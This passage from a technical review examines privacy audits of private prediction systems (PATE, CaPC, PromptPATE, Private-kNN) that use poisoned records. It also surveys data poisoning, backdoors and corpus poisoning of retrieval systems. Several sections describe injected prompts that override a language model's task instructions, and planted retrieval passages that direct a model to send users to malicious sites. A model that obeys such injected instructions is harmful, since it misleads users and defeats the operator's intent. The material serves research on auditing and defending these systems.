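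In *Private-kNN*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) objected that PATE divides the data too finely among its teachers: on CIFAR-10, 250 teachers get 200 images each and reach less than 50% accuracy. Instead of training teachers, their system draws a random sample of the private records for each question, and the $k$ records most similar to the question vote. Adding or removing a record changes at most one of the $k$ voters. The system measures similarity by the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or a text. In the audit, $k$ was 200, each record had a 0.2 chance of entering the sample, and the embeddings came from large pretrained networks.

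| System | What one voter holds | Voters | Noise (standard deviation) | Queries | Poison for natural queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATE | a random 240 or 250 images | 250 (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST) or 200 (CIFAR-10) | 40 or 25 | 1,000 | a mislabelled test image |
| CaPC | a fixed set of the same size | as in PATE | as in PATE | 1,000 | a mislabelled test image |
| PromptPATE | one example in a prompt | 200 | between 20 and 40 | 200 | the best of four altered prompts |
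| Private-kNN | one record | the 200 nearest in the sample | 30 (images) or 20 (text) | 1,000 | a record chosen to vote often |

### Repeated questions: leakage follows control over the vote

The general bound for 1,000 answers from PATE or CaPC converts to an epsilon of about 5.9 with noise of 40, and about 10.2 with noise of 25, so the plots for these two systems run from 0 to 10. The plot for PromptPATE stops at about 3.5, partly because the audit covered only 200 answers. Comparing its bar heights with those of the other systems would therefore be misleading. Chadha and colleagues instead compare each audit result with the exact divergence for the same system.

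By that measure, repeated questions leaked least in PATE, more in CaPC and most in PromptPATE. The PromptPATE audits were tight, and the leakage was nearly maximal. Natural and poisoned records leaked about equally in CaPC and PromptPATE, but the poisoned record leaked more in PATE.

A simple case reproduces this pattern. Suppose a question has two possible labels and 60% of PATE's teachers answer it correctly. The attacker adds the question to the training data, and the teacher that receives the question always repeats the label that came with it.

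- With the correct label, the record changes the vote only if the teacher would otherwise have been wrong, which happens in 40% of training runs.
- With the wrong label, it changes the vote if the teacher would otherwise have been right, in 60% of runs.
- In CaPC the attacker knows which party holds the record, and can pick a question which that party reliably gets wrong without it, or reliably gets right. Either kind of record then changes the vote in nearly every run.

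This audit took each answer separately, so the leakage depends on roughly the square of these rates. In PATE, the natural record would leak about 16% of what it leaks in CaPC, and the poisoned record about 36%.

In PromptPATE the attacker has even more control, because each teacher has only one example. In Nat-MIAQ, the attacker replaces that example with a question and its correct answer, then submits the same question. Pois-MIAQ works the same way but uses a wrong answer. A language model whose prompt contains a question and an answer to it will usually repeat that answer, so the attacker only needs a question where the repeated answer changes the vote.

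These results need two corrections. First, the most revealing questions were selected after the fact, which favours those whose estimates happened to come out high, so the stated 95% confidence doesn't strictly hold for them. Second, adding up the leakage from separate answers can greatly overstate PATE's total, because the answers share one set of teachers. The sum is valid for PromptPATE, so PATE's true leakage on repeated questions may be even further below PromptPATE's.

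Later audits of voting over prompts also found substantial leakage when the attacker chooses the question. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, planted canaries such as random strings, and in some attacks asked the model whether the string was in its prompt. They detected the canary more often as the proved epsilon rose. Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *SnapAudit*, tested private voting on AG News and TREC with Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the language model 10,000 times without noise, which gave nearly identical votes each time, and simulated 400,000 noisy releases from those votes. Their lower bounds on epsilon came close to the proved value. In both studies the attacker asked directly about the planted record, so neither shows how well such a record works on questions someone else chose.

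### Natural queries: far less leakage in every system

In all four systems, the measured leakage was much lower with natural queries than with either repeated-question attack. Among the three systems that use teachers, PATE leaked far less than CaPC, which leaked less than PromptPATE. Chadha and colleagues call PATE's leakage negligible and PromptPATE's significant.

They give two reasons for the fall. First, the teachers agree on many natural queries, which lowered both the proved bounds and the exact divergences, and a better poisoned record would not change that. Second, the audit results were well below the exact divergences, which suggests that the record often failed to change its teacher's vote on other questions.

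The comparison between PATE and CaPC is the clearest evidence that the ease of poisoning matters, because the two systems differ only in how they split the data. In CaPC, a party always trains on the planted image alongside the same other images, so if the planted image changes the party's vote on a borderline question, it is likely to do so again whenever the party retrains. In PATE, the planted image joins a different random set in each run, so an effect that depends on the other images appears in only some runs, and the average change in the vote becomes very small.

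The increase in leakage from CaPC to PromptPATE is harder to interpret because PromptPATE classified text instead of images, answered a fifth as many queries, and used a language model that can follow instructions. The increase fits the idea that teachers with less data are easier to poison, but the audit did not vary the amount of data per teacher while keeping everything else the same.

Agreement among PATE's teachers probably explains the low leakage on MNIST better than on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues reported teacher accuracy under 50% with almost the same division of CIFAR-10 that the audit used. Teachers that weak should disagree on many ordinary queries, so if the leakage was still negligible, the mislabelled photograph must have had little consistent effect on their votes. Chadha and colleagues also tried gradient matching, a standard poisoning technique, but found no poisoned record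 that worked better than a simple mislabelled image.

PATE's low result may also be partly statistical, because the 2-cut formula can miss a record that only occasionally changes a vote. A poisoned record with a "negligible" result could therefore still have a small effect on many questions. In their impact statement, Chadha and colleagues acknowledge that others might use the results to justify privacy settings that stop these attacks but not stronger ones.

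The measured leakage also depends on the choice of test questions. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found that leakage in private text generation can look artificially small when the text is repetitive, because their ensemble tends to agree on such text. A test set of clearly written digits could have a similar effect on an audit of PATE. If a service received harder inputs than those in its test set, more queries would be contested and the exact divergence would rise, even with the same poison.

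The general procedure that Chadha and colleagues audited answers every query, whereas PromptPATE and Private-kNN refuse contested ones, using the screening step from the 2018 version of PATE. In Private-kNN, a label needs the support of roughly 60% of the voters after noise is added, and about half of the queries fail this test. Screening would reduce the number of labels released on contested queries. But whether a query passes also depends on the private votes, and Zhu and colleagues report that screening uses the largest share of PATE's privacy budget. Since the audit covers only the released labels, we can't tell from it whether screening would reduce or increase leakage overall.

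### Four ways to poison a prompt

Chadha and colleagues compared four poisons against PromptPATE using natural queries. Their main plot shows the poison that caused the most leakage on each dataset, and an appendix plots the four separately. In each case the attacker controls one of the 200 prompts.

Two of the poisons are mislabelled examples. The "confident" attack gives a wrong label to a text on which the most teachers agree. The "unconfident" attack does the same to the text on which the top two labels are closest. Both leave the task description intact, so they work only if the model generalises from one wrong example to other texts. This is plausible for texts similar to the example, but less so for others.

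The other two change the instructions. The "all same" prompt tells the model to answer 1 whatever the text and to ignore any other instruction. The "mapping" prompt gives the model the wrong numbers for the categories and an example that uses them. Chadha and colleagues attribute PromptPATE's leakage to how easy it is to write a prompt that permanently changes a teacher's behaviour on all queries. This explanation fits the altered instructions better than the mislabelled examples.

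These attacks aren't ideal even when the model obeys perfectly. The fixed answer changes nothing when the teacher would have answered 1 anyway. If the teacher is usually right, the attack would change about three quarters of its votes with four equally common news topics, but many of those votes would go to a label with little other support. With two equally common sentiments, it would change only about half the votes, though every changed vote would go to the only other label.

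The mapping attack deals with this by targeting the label that most often comes second to each correct label. The prompt printed for AG News maps both sports and business stories to the number for science and technology, and science stories to the number for business. World news keeps its correct number, so the false mapping should not change the model's vote on those stories. The attack also depends on the model following a confusing instruction.

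The two altered instructions assume a more powerful attacker than someone who contributes a single labelled text, because in the printed prompts they replace the operator's own description of the task. An outside contributor would have to hide the instruction inside the text of an example and hope that the model followed it, which Chadha and colleagues did not test. The attack is still a legitimate audit of the noisy vote, because the proof covers any change to one teacher's vote, but it may overestimate what a contributor could achieve.

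Even so, the PromptPATE result shows that leakage can be more than negligible with natural queries. When a single change reliably affects one teacher's answers to many queries, an audit can detect the change with only 200 natural queries.

### Finding a record that votes often

In Private-kNN a poisoned record has no model to influence. It affects an answer only by being one of the 200 voters, so the attacker can calculate how often that will happen. Chadha and colleagues define $E(x)$ as the expected number of queries in which a record $x$ votes:

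$$E(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n_Q} \Pr[x \text{ is among the } k \text{ voters for query } q_i],$$

where $n_Q$ is the number of queries. Suppose $x$ is the $r$-th closest private record to a query, and each record enters the sample with probability $\gamma$. If $r \le k$, then $x$ votes whenever the sample includes it, so its probability of voting is $\gamma$. If $r > k$, the sample must include $x$ and also fewer than $k$ of the $r - 1$ closer records, which gives

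$$\Pr[x \text{ votes}] = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{r-1}{i} \gamma^{i+1} (1-\gamma)^{r-1-i}.$$

With the audit's values of $k = 200$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, a sample contains on average 200 of the 1,000 records closest to the query. A record's probability of voting is about 0.19 in 900th place, about 0.10 around 1,000th and about 0.01 around 1,100th, so a record has to be among roughly the thousand closest to vote regularly.

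Most records rarely do this. Each query has 200 voters, so 1,000 queries produce 200,000 votes across all the private records. That averages 4 votes per record on CIFAR-10, 3 on SST-2 (67,300 records), and fewer than 2 on AG News (120,000 records). The maximum is $\gamma n_Q = 200$, for a record that is close to every query.

Chadha and colleagues tried three poisoned records against natural queries. The first two were the training record and the test record with the highest $E(x)$, each given a wrong label. For the third, the attacker could choose any embedding, even one that belongs to no real image or text. To construct it, the researchers took all the test points with a particular label and counted how often each private record appeared among their nearest neighbours. They then averaged these neighbours' embeddings, giving more weight to those that appeared more often.

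An average of this kind is closer to a typical query than most real records are. If two points come independently from the same distribution, the expected squared distance between them is twice that from either point to the distribution's mean. Real records tend to lie away from the mean in different directions, and they are close only to queries that lie in similar directions.

The method worked especially well for text, where $E(x)$ came close to its maximum of 200. The artificial record must therefore have been among the closest to nearly every query, including queries with labels different from the one used to construct it. On the text datasets, it leaked about twice as much, measured in epsilon, as a mislabelled real record. If leakage grows with the order as it does for Gaussian noise, the conversion to epsilon means that doubling a small epsilon corresponds to nearly four times the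 underlying divergence.

This is the most direct evidence in the study that a weak poison can make natural queries look safer than they are. A better poison record doubled the result with the same data, voting procedure and kind of query. The improved attack may not be the strongest possible, because $E(x)$ counts votes regardless of whether they matter. A vote changes nothing if the neighbour it displaces had the same label, and it reveals very little when the other 199 voters largely agree. An attacker could instead look for a record that votes for a label close to winning on contested queries.

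Random sampling leaves even the artificial record out of four answers in five, which cuts the leakage of each answer to roughly a twenty-fifth of what it would be if the record always voted. Repeating questions still increased leakage, and natural and poisoned records gave similar results. The leakage from all the attacks remained far below the proven bound for Private-kNN, which does not account for agreement among the voters.

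An attacker who can submit only texts or images would also have to find one whose embedding is near the centre, and the audit did not show that such an input exists. The realistic risk is probably between the results for real records and the result for the artificial one. An attacker who can submit embeddings directly would not need to find such a text or image.

A later version of nearest-neighbour voting could make this strategy less useful. In *“Private Prediction Strikes Back!” Private Kernelized Nearest Neighbors with Individual Rényi Filter* (2023), each record has its own privacy budget and stops voting once that budget runs out. A record that voted on nearly every query would reach its limit early, while a typical record that votes only a few times could keep voting for much longer.

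## Why is it hard for one poisoned record to change many answers?

In PATE and CaPC, a poisoned record leaks information only on queries where it changes its teacher's vote and the other teachers are closely divided. An attacker who is allowed to repeat a query needs only one that meets both conditions, but an attacker limited to natural queries needs the same record to leak information on many different ones.

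### Leakage grows with the square of the flip rate

The flip rate $f$ is the probability that the poisoned record changes its teacher's vote on a given query. Chadha and colleagues don't give a formula that connects it to leakage, but one follows from the definition of the Rényi divergence. Let $P$ be the distribution of the released label without the poisoned record, and $P^*$ the distribution after the vote changes. If the change happens in a share $f$ of training runs, regardless of how the other teachers vote, the attacker faces the mixture

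$$P_f = (1-f)\,P + f\,P^* .$$

Every label's probability therefore moves by only $f$ times the full shift. At order 2 the divergence depends on the squares of these movements:

$$D_2(P_f \,\|\, P) = \ln\left(1 + f^2 \chi^2\right) \approx f^2 \chi^2 .$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures the distance between $P^*$ and $P$. It is about 0.0018 for the contested query with votes of 110–90. Halving the flip rate cuts the leakage to a quarter. The same rule holds approximately at other orders when the shifts are small.

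The table applies the rule to invented but plausible numbers. It assumes that a guaranteed flip on a contested query leaks 0.0018, that leakage adds up across queries, and that the remaining natural queries are so one-sided that they leak nothing.

| Queries | Flip rate | Leakage per query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one contested question, repeated 1,000 times | 0.5 | 0.00045 | 0.45 |
| 50 contested questions among the natural queries | 0.01 | 0.00000018 | 0.000009 |
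| the same 50 questions, with a perfect poison | 1 | 0.0018 | 0.09 |

The repeated question leaks 50,000 times as much as the natural queries in the second row. A factor of 20 comes from having 1,000 contested answers instead of 50, and no poison can remove it. The remaining factor of 2,500 comes from the flip rate. A perfect poison would multiply the result for natural queries by 10,000, bringing it to a fifth of the result for the repeated question.

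Adding the leakages ignores that all the answers come from the same teachers, so it can greatly overstate the total for the repeated question. The effect is small in the second row. If the record changed all fifty votes in the same 1% of training runs and none in the rest, the total would be 0.0000094 instead of 0.000009.

The square also means that weak influence over many votes leaks very little. A record that always changes one contested vote and a record that changes each of 100 contested votes 1% of the time both change one vote per training run on average, but the first leaks 0.0018 and the second 0.000018. A good poison for natural queries therefore has to affect many votes and change each of them reliably.

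### Why random partitions lower the flip rate

A PATE teacher for MNIST learns from 240 images, about 24 of each digit. If the auditor adds a 7 with the label "1", the teacher still trains on all the correctly labelled 7s. It may well learn the wrong label for the planted image, or for one that looks very similar. For other 7s, the correct examples favour the right label, so the planted image changes the teacher's vote only if that vote was already close to switching.

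Whether the teacher was close to switching its vote depends on its other images, which are random in PATE and fixed in CaPC. Suppose a poisoned record changes the vote on some query for one in twenty of the possible sets of other images. The flip rate in PATE is then 5%. In CaPC, an attacker who knows the data could plant the record with a party whose images make it work, which would give a flip rate close to 100% and about 400 times the leakage. With some sets of images, the record may even push the vote in the opposite direction, and those changes cancel out when the attacker sees only the average over training runs.

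Chadha and colleagues conclude that a stronger attack on PATE would have to be robust to this randomness. To find one, an auditor could test each candidate record on many random partitions and keep the record with the highest average effect. Research on poisoning ordinary models suggests that this approach can work, at least for a single target.

### Gradient matching

Much of that research concerns an attacker who wants a model to misclassify one image, called the target, without anyone noticing that the training data has changed. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that Chadha and colleagues tried to adapt. It exploits how neural networks learn. Training repeatedly computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters to reduce its errors on the training data.

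The attacker first computes the gradient $g_t$ that would teach the network to give the target the wrong label. The attacker then takes a set of ordinary training images and alters their pixels slightly, leaving their labels correct, until their combined gradient $g_p$ points in nearly the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\| \, \|g_p\|},$$

which is zero when the two directions coincide. If the match holds throughout training, each step that fits the altered images also moves the network toward misclassifying the target, even though the target never appears in the training data.

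On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues altered 500 of the 50,000 training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. Newly trained networks then gave the target the attacker's chosen label in 90% of cases. The attack could also work despite randomness in training. Success fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim randomly shifted and mirrored the images during training, a common practice, but rose to 91% when the attacker simulated the same changes while crafting the poison. In a small test on the larger ImageNet dataset, the attack worked in all five runs even after the victim discarded a random half of the data, including some of the poisoned images.

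The method keeps its pixel changes small and its labels correct to get past a human reviewer, which an auditor doesn't need to do. Without that constraint, as Geiping and colleagues point out, the best single poison for a single target is the target image itself with the wrong label. The audit's simple mislabelled image is already a poison of this kind. Optimisation can improve on it only by making one record affect several queries at once, and the audit's gradient-matching poisons did no better at this than the mislabelled image.

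A simplified geometric argument may explain why. Suppose the gradients for $n$ target queries have equal length and are all at right angles, so that learning one wrong answer doesn't help the model learn the others. The direction that best matches all of them equally has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, which is 0.25 for 16 queries and 0.03 for 1,000. If the flip rate is proportional to this similarity, and leakage to the square of the flip rate, each query leaks $1/n$ as much as a single target would. All $n$ queries together then leak only as much as one query targeted alone.

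Spreading a record's effect across several targets can still help in two cases. If the record is more than strong enough to change one vote, some of its strength can be used on others, because a flip rate can't exceed 1. And if the targets' gradients partly point the same way, one record can affect all of them without losing as much strength.

### Several targets at once

Geiping and colleagues tested their method on several targets at a time, choosing the images at random. The table gives their success rates and two columns calculated from them. The first is the average number of targets the attack changed. The second is the number of targets multiplied by the square of the success rate, the quantity that would matter for leakage if all targets were equally contested.

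| Targets | Altered images | Success per target | Targets changed on average | Targets × success² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 500 | 65% | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 500 | 36% | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 65% | 2.60 | 1.69 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 26% | 2.05 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 18% | 2.90 | 0.53 |

With 2,000 altered images, going from 4 targets to 16 slightly increased the number of changed answers but cut the value in the last column by more than two thirds. That value rises much above its single-target level only with four targets and 2,000 images. Geiping and colleagues explain that random targets have little in common, so the poisons for one hardly help with another, which is close to the geometric argument.

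The last column is only a rough guide. If some targets in a group were much easier than others, the true sum of squares would be higher than the average success rate implies. These attacks also used hundreds of altered images, while the auditor has one record. The proportions are closer, since one record among 240 is 0.4% of a teacher's data, and 500 among 50,000 is 1%. The auditor's record can also carry a wrong label.

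Altering the training images barely affected the model's other answers, lowering accuracy on the other test images by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. This suits an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but an auditor using natural queries needs a poison that changes many answers. Much of the poisoning literature has therefore aimed for narrow effects that make a poison useless in this kind of audit.

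Attacks on several images work better when the images are related. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) uses five poisoned images to attack a single photograph, and also five to attack many unseen photographs of one car from different angles. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) follows the same idea and reports decent success when poisons make up 0.2% of the training set. Success improved as the attacker saw more views of the object. When the attacker targeted a wider group of similar objects, success depended more on the number of poisons.

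In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues describe an attacker who chooses a group of similar data points, rather than a single object, and causes errors on new, unaltered members of that group. This comes closest to what an audit on natural queries requires, and Jagielski later co-wrote the audit of private prediction.

Contested queries may form groups of this kind. On handwritten digits, many close votes probably involve the same few confusions, such as sloppy 4s that look like 9s. A record that shifted a teacher's boundary between those two digits could affect many of these queries together. It wouldn't need to affect clear 7s, which leak almost nothing. The optimiser would have to weight each query by how contested it is, instead of treating all natural queries alike. Chadha and colleagues don't report such an attack, which would still have to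 work with a single record and across random partitions.

### What certified defences say about the vote

Splitting the data among many models and letting them vote is also a defence against poisoning. Research on this defence shows how much of the difficulty comes from the vote itself. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, assign each training record to one of $k$ partitions using a hash function, which computes the partition from the record's own content. They train one model per partition and release the plain majority answer. If the leading label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then, apart from a small adjustment for ties, the answer can't change as long as the attacker adds or removes at most

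$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

records, since each one can close the gap by at most two.

The guarantees vary greatly between datasets. With 1,200 partitions of MNIST, at least half of the test images kept their correct label no matter which 448 records were added or removed. With 250 partitions of CIFAR-10, this held for only 5 records. More partitions mean more votes for the attacker to overturn, but each model learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the individual models were right only 35% of the time.

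We can use these figures to estimate how many natural queries are contested. The CIFAR-10 vote was right on 55.65% of test images, but it was both right and safe against six poisons on fewer than 50%. So on more than 5% of the images, the correct label led by no more than about a dozen votes. The audit of PATE used similar partitions, though different networks, and added noise with a standard deviation of 25, which could easily overturn such a lead. A thousand natural queries on CIFAR-10 would therefore include at least fifty contested ones, and probably many more among the images that the vote got wrong. This is further evidence that PATE's low measured leakage on CIFAR-10 comes more from low flip rates than from agreement among the teachers.

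The guarantee from Levine and Feizi applies to each test image separately, and the attacker may need different poisons for different images. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines how many answers the same poisons could change together. Bagging means training models on samples of the data and combining their votes. The paper's method searches for the set of models an attacker could corrupt to change the most answers. This search is a hard integer optimisation problem, so for large test sets the method splits it into smaller parts and gives an upper limit on the number of changed answers instead of the exact number.

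For 100 models and five inserted records, the limits out of 10,000 test images were:

- on Fashion-MNIST, 369 changed answers, compared with 462 when counting each image separately;
- on CIFAR-10, 1,863 changed answers, compared with 2,315.

Considering all the answers together lowers the limit by about a fifth, because the attacker must choose one set of five models for all of them. Almost a fifth of the CIFAR-10 answers are still open to attack.

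These limits rest on Chen and colleagues' extreme assumption that an attacker who changes anything in a model's training data can set that model's vote on every query, which means a flip rate of 1. Under that assumption, a few poisons could overturn many answers, so the vote alone doesn't make natural queries safe. Their safety also depends on a single record being unable to take over a model that has learned from hundreds of others, and the certificates don't measure how much protection that gives.

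A certificate also differs from a privacy guarantee in what counts as a change. Without noise, one added record can change an answer only if the leading labels are almost tied. With noise, one vote no longer decides a near-tie for certain, but it slightly shifts the probabilities on all moderately close queries. A query can therefore be certified against one poisoned record and still leak a little about that record.

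There may be little room for a fundamentally stronger defence of this type. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partitioning and voting would come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

### Why backdoors don't help

A backdoor seems to offer what the auditor is missing, because one poisoning attack can affect any number of images. The attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them a chosen label. The model learns to associate the mark with that label, so when the attacker later adds the mark to any other image, the model gives the chosen label.

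Geiping and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as a trade-off in which the attacker doesn't need to know the target images in advance but must be able to alter them at test time. An attacker limited to natural queries can't alter them. The flip rate may be close to 1 on images with the trigger, but it will usually be close to 0 on unaltered test images, which are the only ones the system answers. A good backdoor is designed to stay inactive on ordinary inputs because the model's owner might otherwise notice it.

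The attacker could instead pick a trigger that already occurs in natural queries, such as a blue background in photographs or a common word in film reviews. But a feature that is common in the queries is usually also common in the teacher's training data, where it appears with correct labels. The model would learn from those records that the feature doesn't determine the answer. A rare feature would have fewer correctly labeled records counteracting it, but it would also affect fewer queries. An attack that uses a rare feature is much like an attack on a subpopulation, and likewise needs a group of contested queries that have something in common.

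Partitioning also limits backdoor attacks when the attacker can alter the queries. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantees for voting cover these attacks as long as the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data.

### Systems in which one record reaches many queries

One record can affect many answers if the system uses it again for each query, as PromptPATE does with a planted instruction and Private-kNN does with a record close to the average query. A PATE teacher, in contrast, uses the record only during training, which leaves just a small change in the model's parameters.

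Research on search systems offers more evidence about records that a system consults directly. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program compares the embedding of a user's question with those of stored passages, picks the closest passages and gives them to a language model as background for its answer. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants a passage in the collection and tries to get it picked for as many questions as possible. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) planted up to 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection. More than half of the questions then brought up a planted passage, even with the search models that were harder to attack. The same passages were also picked for unseen questions in other subject areas.

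Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, work out what the ideal passage looks like. If $e(q)$ is the embedding of question $q$ and $Q$ is a sample of the questions that the attacker cares about, the best single passage $p$ maximises

$$\left( \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} e(q) \right) \cdot e(p).$$

The passage should therefore lie in the direction of the average question, much like the artificial record in the audit of Private-kNN. The attacker has to find real text with such an embedding, which Ben-Tov and Sharif do by repeatedly swapping words, guided by the search model's gradients. In one demonstration, a single passage appeared among the top ten results for over 65% of unseen questions about one concept. Whether an attacker who can submit only text could exploit Private-kNN is still an open question. The demonstration shows that text close to a chosen average can exist,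 but the crafted text often reads as nonsense, and the embedding models differ from the one in the audit.

Even in this favourable setting, questions on all subjects were much harder to capture than questions on one, and Ben-Tov and Sharif needed a relatively high share of planted passages to attack a wide mixture of them. Search models whose embeddings cluster in one region tended to be more vulnerable, presumably because a passage near the average is then near most questions. This clustering may also explain why the artificial record in Private-kNN did so well on text.

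In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) target questions on mixed subjects. They sort the questions into groups of similar ones, keep the groups about equal in size, and craft one text for each group. Every text has a part that gets it retrieved and a fixed instruction that tells the language model what to answer, for instance to send the user to a malicious website. With 100 such texts in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of 500 to 2,000 varied questions, but each text had to cover only 5 to 20 questions on average. Geng and colleagues group the questions because it is hard for a single text to resemble very different questions at once.

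Most attacks on search systems assume that the attacker knows the target question. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) criticises this assumption as often unrealistic, and work from 2026 has relaxed it only in part. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) still pairs every target question with its own planted document. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) optimises each passage over several variants of a question, so that it survives rewording. *Confundo* (2026) trains a language model to write poisoned texts, and this generator remains effective on questions outside its training set. However, only the generator's ability to write poison carries over to new questions. An attacker could use it to write a thousand texts for a thousand unrelated questions, but the audit of private prediction allowed only one record.

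## Does injecting several poisoned records give a tighter audit?

An auditor can inject several poisoned records when one is too weak. This makes the attack stronger, but it doesn't necessarily raise the lower bound on epsilon, because differential privacy guarantees less protection for a group of records than for a single one. The benefit depends on whether the auditor tries to detect the whole group or treats each record as a separate test within a single training run. Chadha and colleagues outlined the group approach for private prediction and named sets of separate canaries as future work, but tested neither.

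### What a group has to achieve

Group privacy is the weaker guarantee that follows from a one-record guarantee when several records change at once. It has an exact form for a system that releases a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If $m$ records can move the count by $m$, the one-record bound of $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$ becomes

$$D_\alpha \le \frac{m^2 \alpha}{2\sigma^2}.$$

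Ten records may therefore leak 100 times as much as one without breaking the guarantee. The auditor learns something new about single records only if the group's leakage, divided by 100, exceeds what one poison achieved alone. For mechanisms in general, Chadha and colleagues quote a much looser rule, which multiplies the bound by $3^m$ and holds only at order $\alpha/2^m$, so even $m = 1$ allows three times the original divergence.

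Leakage also grows with the square of the flip rate. If each poisoned record adds the same amount to the flip rate, ten records leak 100 times as much as one, but the audit is only as tight as it would be with one. The table assumes that a single poisoned record has a flip rate of 1%.

| Flip rate with ten poisons | Leakage relative to one poison | After division by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 0.25 |
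| 10% | 100 | 1 |
| 40% | 1,600 | 16 |

Injecting several poisoned records gives a tighter audit than injecting one only if the flip rate rises faster than the number of records. This could happen with a PATE teacher that has 24 correctly labelled 7s, which might still predict "7" after training on one 7 labelled "1" but predict "1" after training on ten.

However, an auditor who found such a group would not need the group rule. If ten poisons together raise the flip rate from 0 to 40%, and the auditor plants them one after another, at least one of them must add 4 percentage points or more. The auditor can put the earlier poisons in both training sets and test only for that one. The two sets then differ in a single record, so the ordinary guarantee applies and the measured leakage does not have to be divided. A step of 4 points leaks 16 times as much as a flip rate of 1%, the same gain the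 group gives after division, and a larger step leaks more. As long as the shifts in the answers are small, the best such single-record test does at least as well as the group, on one query or on many. The auditor still has to find the right step, and the result describes a training set that already contains poison. Differential privacy covers such sets, though they may be rare in practice.

### Groups in the four systems

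For PATE, Chadha and colleagues suggest planting $m$ poisons in one teacher, and estimate that together they must change the teacher's vote on at least $m^2$ natural queries. This is because the permitted leakage grows with the square of the number of poisons, while the actual leakage grows only in proportion to the number of queries. Suppose 1,000 natural queries include fifty contested ones. Seven poisons that changed the teacher's vote on all fifty would just beat one poison that changed it on a single query, but eight would not.

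This plan is hard to carry out in PATE, which splits records among teachers at random. With 250 teachers, ten poisons land in ten different teachers in about 83% of training runs. They then change ten times as many votes on average as one poison and leak about 100 times as much, so after dividing by 100 the auditor reports about the same leakage as with one poison. If all ten reached the same teacher, that teacher would still have only one vote. The group could leak no more than a single perfect poison, and the auditor could report at most 1% of that after the division. A group might improve on a very weak poison in PATE, but it can't bring the audit close to the proved bound this way.

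In CaPC, the attacker can plant all the poisons with one party, where they affect only one vote. The proved bound stays the same even if the attacker replaces every record the party holds. Chadha and colleagues expect this to allow stronger lower bounds, and it probably would, since a party that trained only on mislabelled images could vote for a wrong label on nearly every natural query. But the two datasets would then differ in a whole party's data, so the result would be a lower bound on the leakage per party, not per record. If a training method were so robust that no single record ever changed the vote, the leakage per record would be zero, yet replacing the whole dataset could still cause the maximum leakage per party. The figure per party is relevant to a hospital that wants to hide its participation, but a patient needs the figure per record.

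A weaker statement about records still follows. If training involves no randomness, and replacing all 240 of a party's records one by one changes its vote on 480 queries, then some single replacement must have changed at least two of those votes. The auditor can also compute the leakage per party without training the poisoned party, by moving one vote to the runner-up on every natural query and applying the formula for the exact divergence. This produces almost the same vote counts as training the poisoned party would.

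In Private-kNN, Chadha and colleagues expect extra poisons to dilute the average effect, because a record affects only the queries close to it. If ten records each cover a separate tenth of the queries, together they leak ten times as much as one, while the group rule allows 100 times as much. Ten near-copies of the best single record would give an audit about as tight as that record alone. The question hardly arises for PromptPATE, where each teacher's prompt contains only one private example.

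### The missing formula

Chadha and colleagues list three conditions that together allow a group audit to match its upper bound:

1. The attack and the dataset produce the most leakage possible.
2. The privacy proof for one changed record is exact.
3. The conversion from one record to a group is exact.

An ordinary audit needs only the first two. The general bound already fails the second for noisy argmax. Chadha and colleagues also lacked an exact conversion for groups. The $m^2$ rule is exact for released counts, but PATE releases only the winning label.

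With 200 teachers, noise of 25 and a vote of 150–50, moving ten votes to the trailing label gives 140–60 and raises that label's chance of winning from 0.23% to 1.18%. This corresponds to a divergence of 0.038 at order 2. The $m^2$ rule divides that by 100, which gives 0.00038 per record. But if the ten votes move one at a time, no single move leaks more than 0.00027, so an auditor who used the rule here would overstate the leakage from each change.

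### A group audit of private training

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, ran a group audit on DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which limits each record's influence on every learning step and adds noise. They trained 200 models with a group of 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images and 200 without it, all with a proved epsilon of 10. The attack scored each model by the highest loss among the 500 images, where loss measures how badly the model fits an image's assigned label. The audit gave a lower bound on epsilon of 3.54 for the group, or 2.67 when training also filtered out suspicious records.

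A single mislabelled image gave 0.73 in the same study, so using 500 images raised the result only about fivefold. Modi and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a group's epsilon to grow in proportion to its size. This fits the $m^2$ rule, because epsilon behaves roughly like the square root of the divergence. They warn that an auditor can't formally divide by the group's size, but doing so gives about 0.007 per record, a hundredth of the single-image result.

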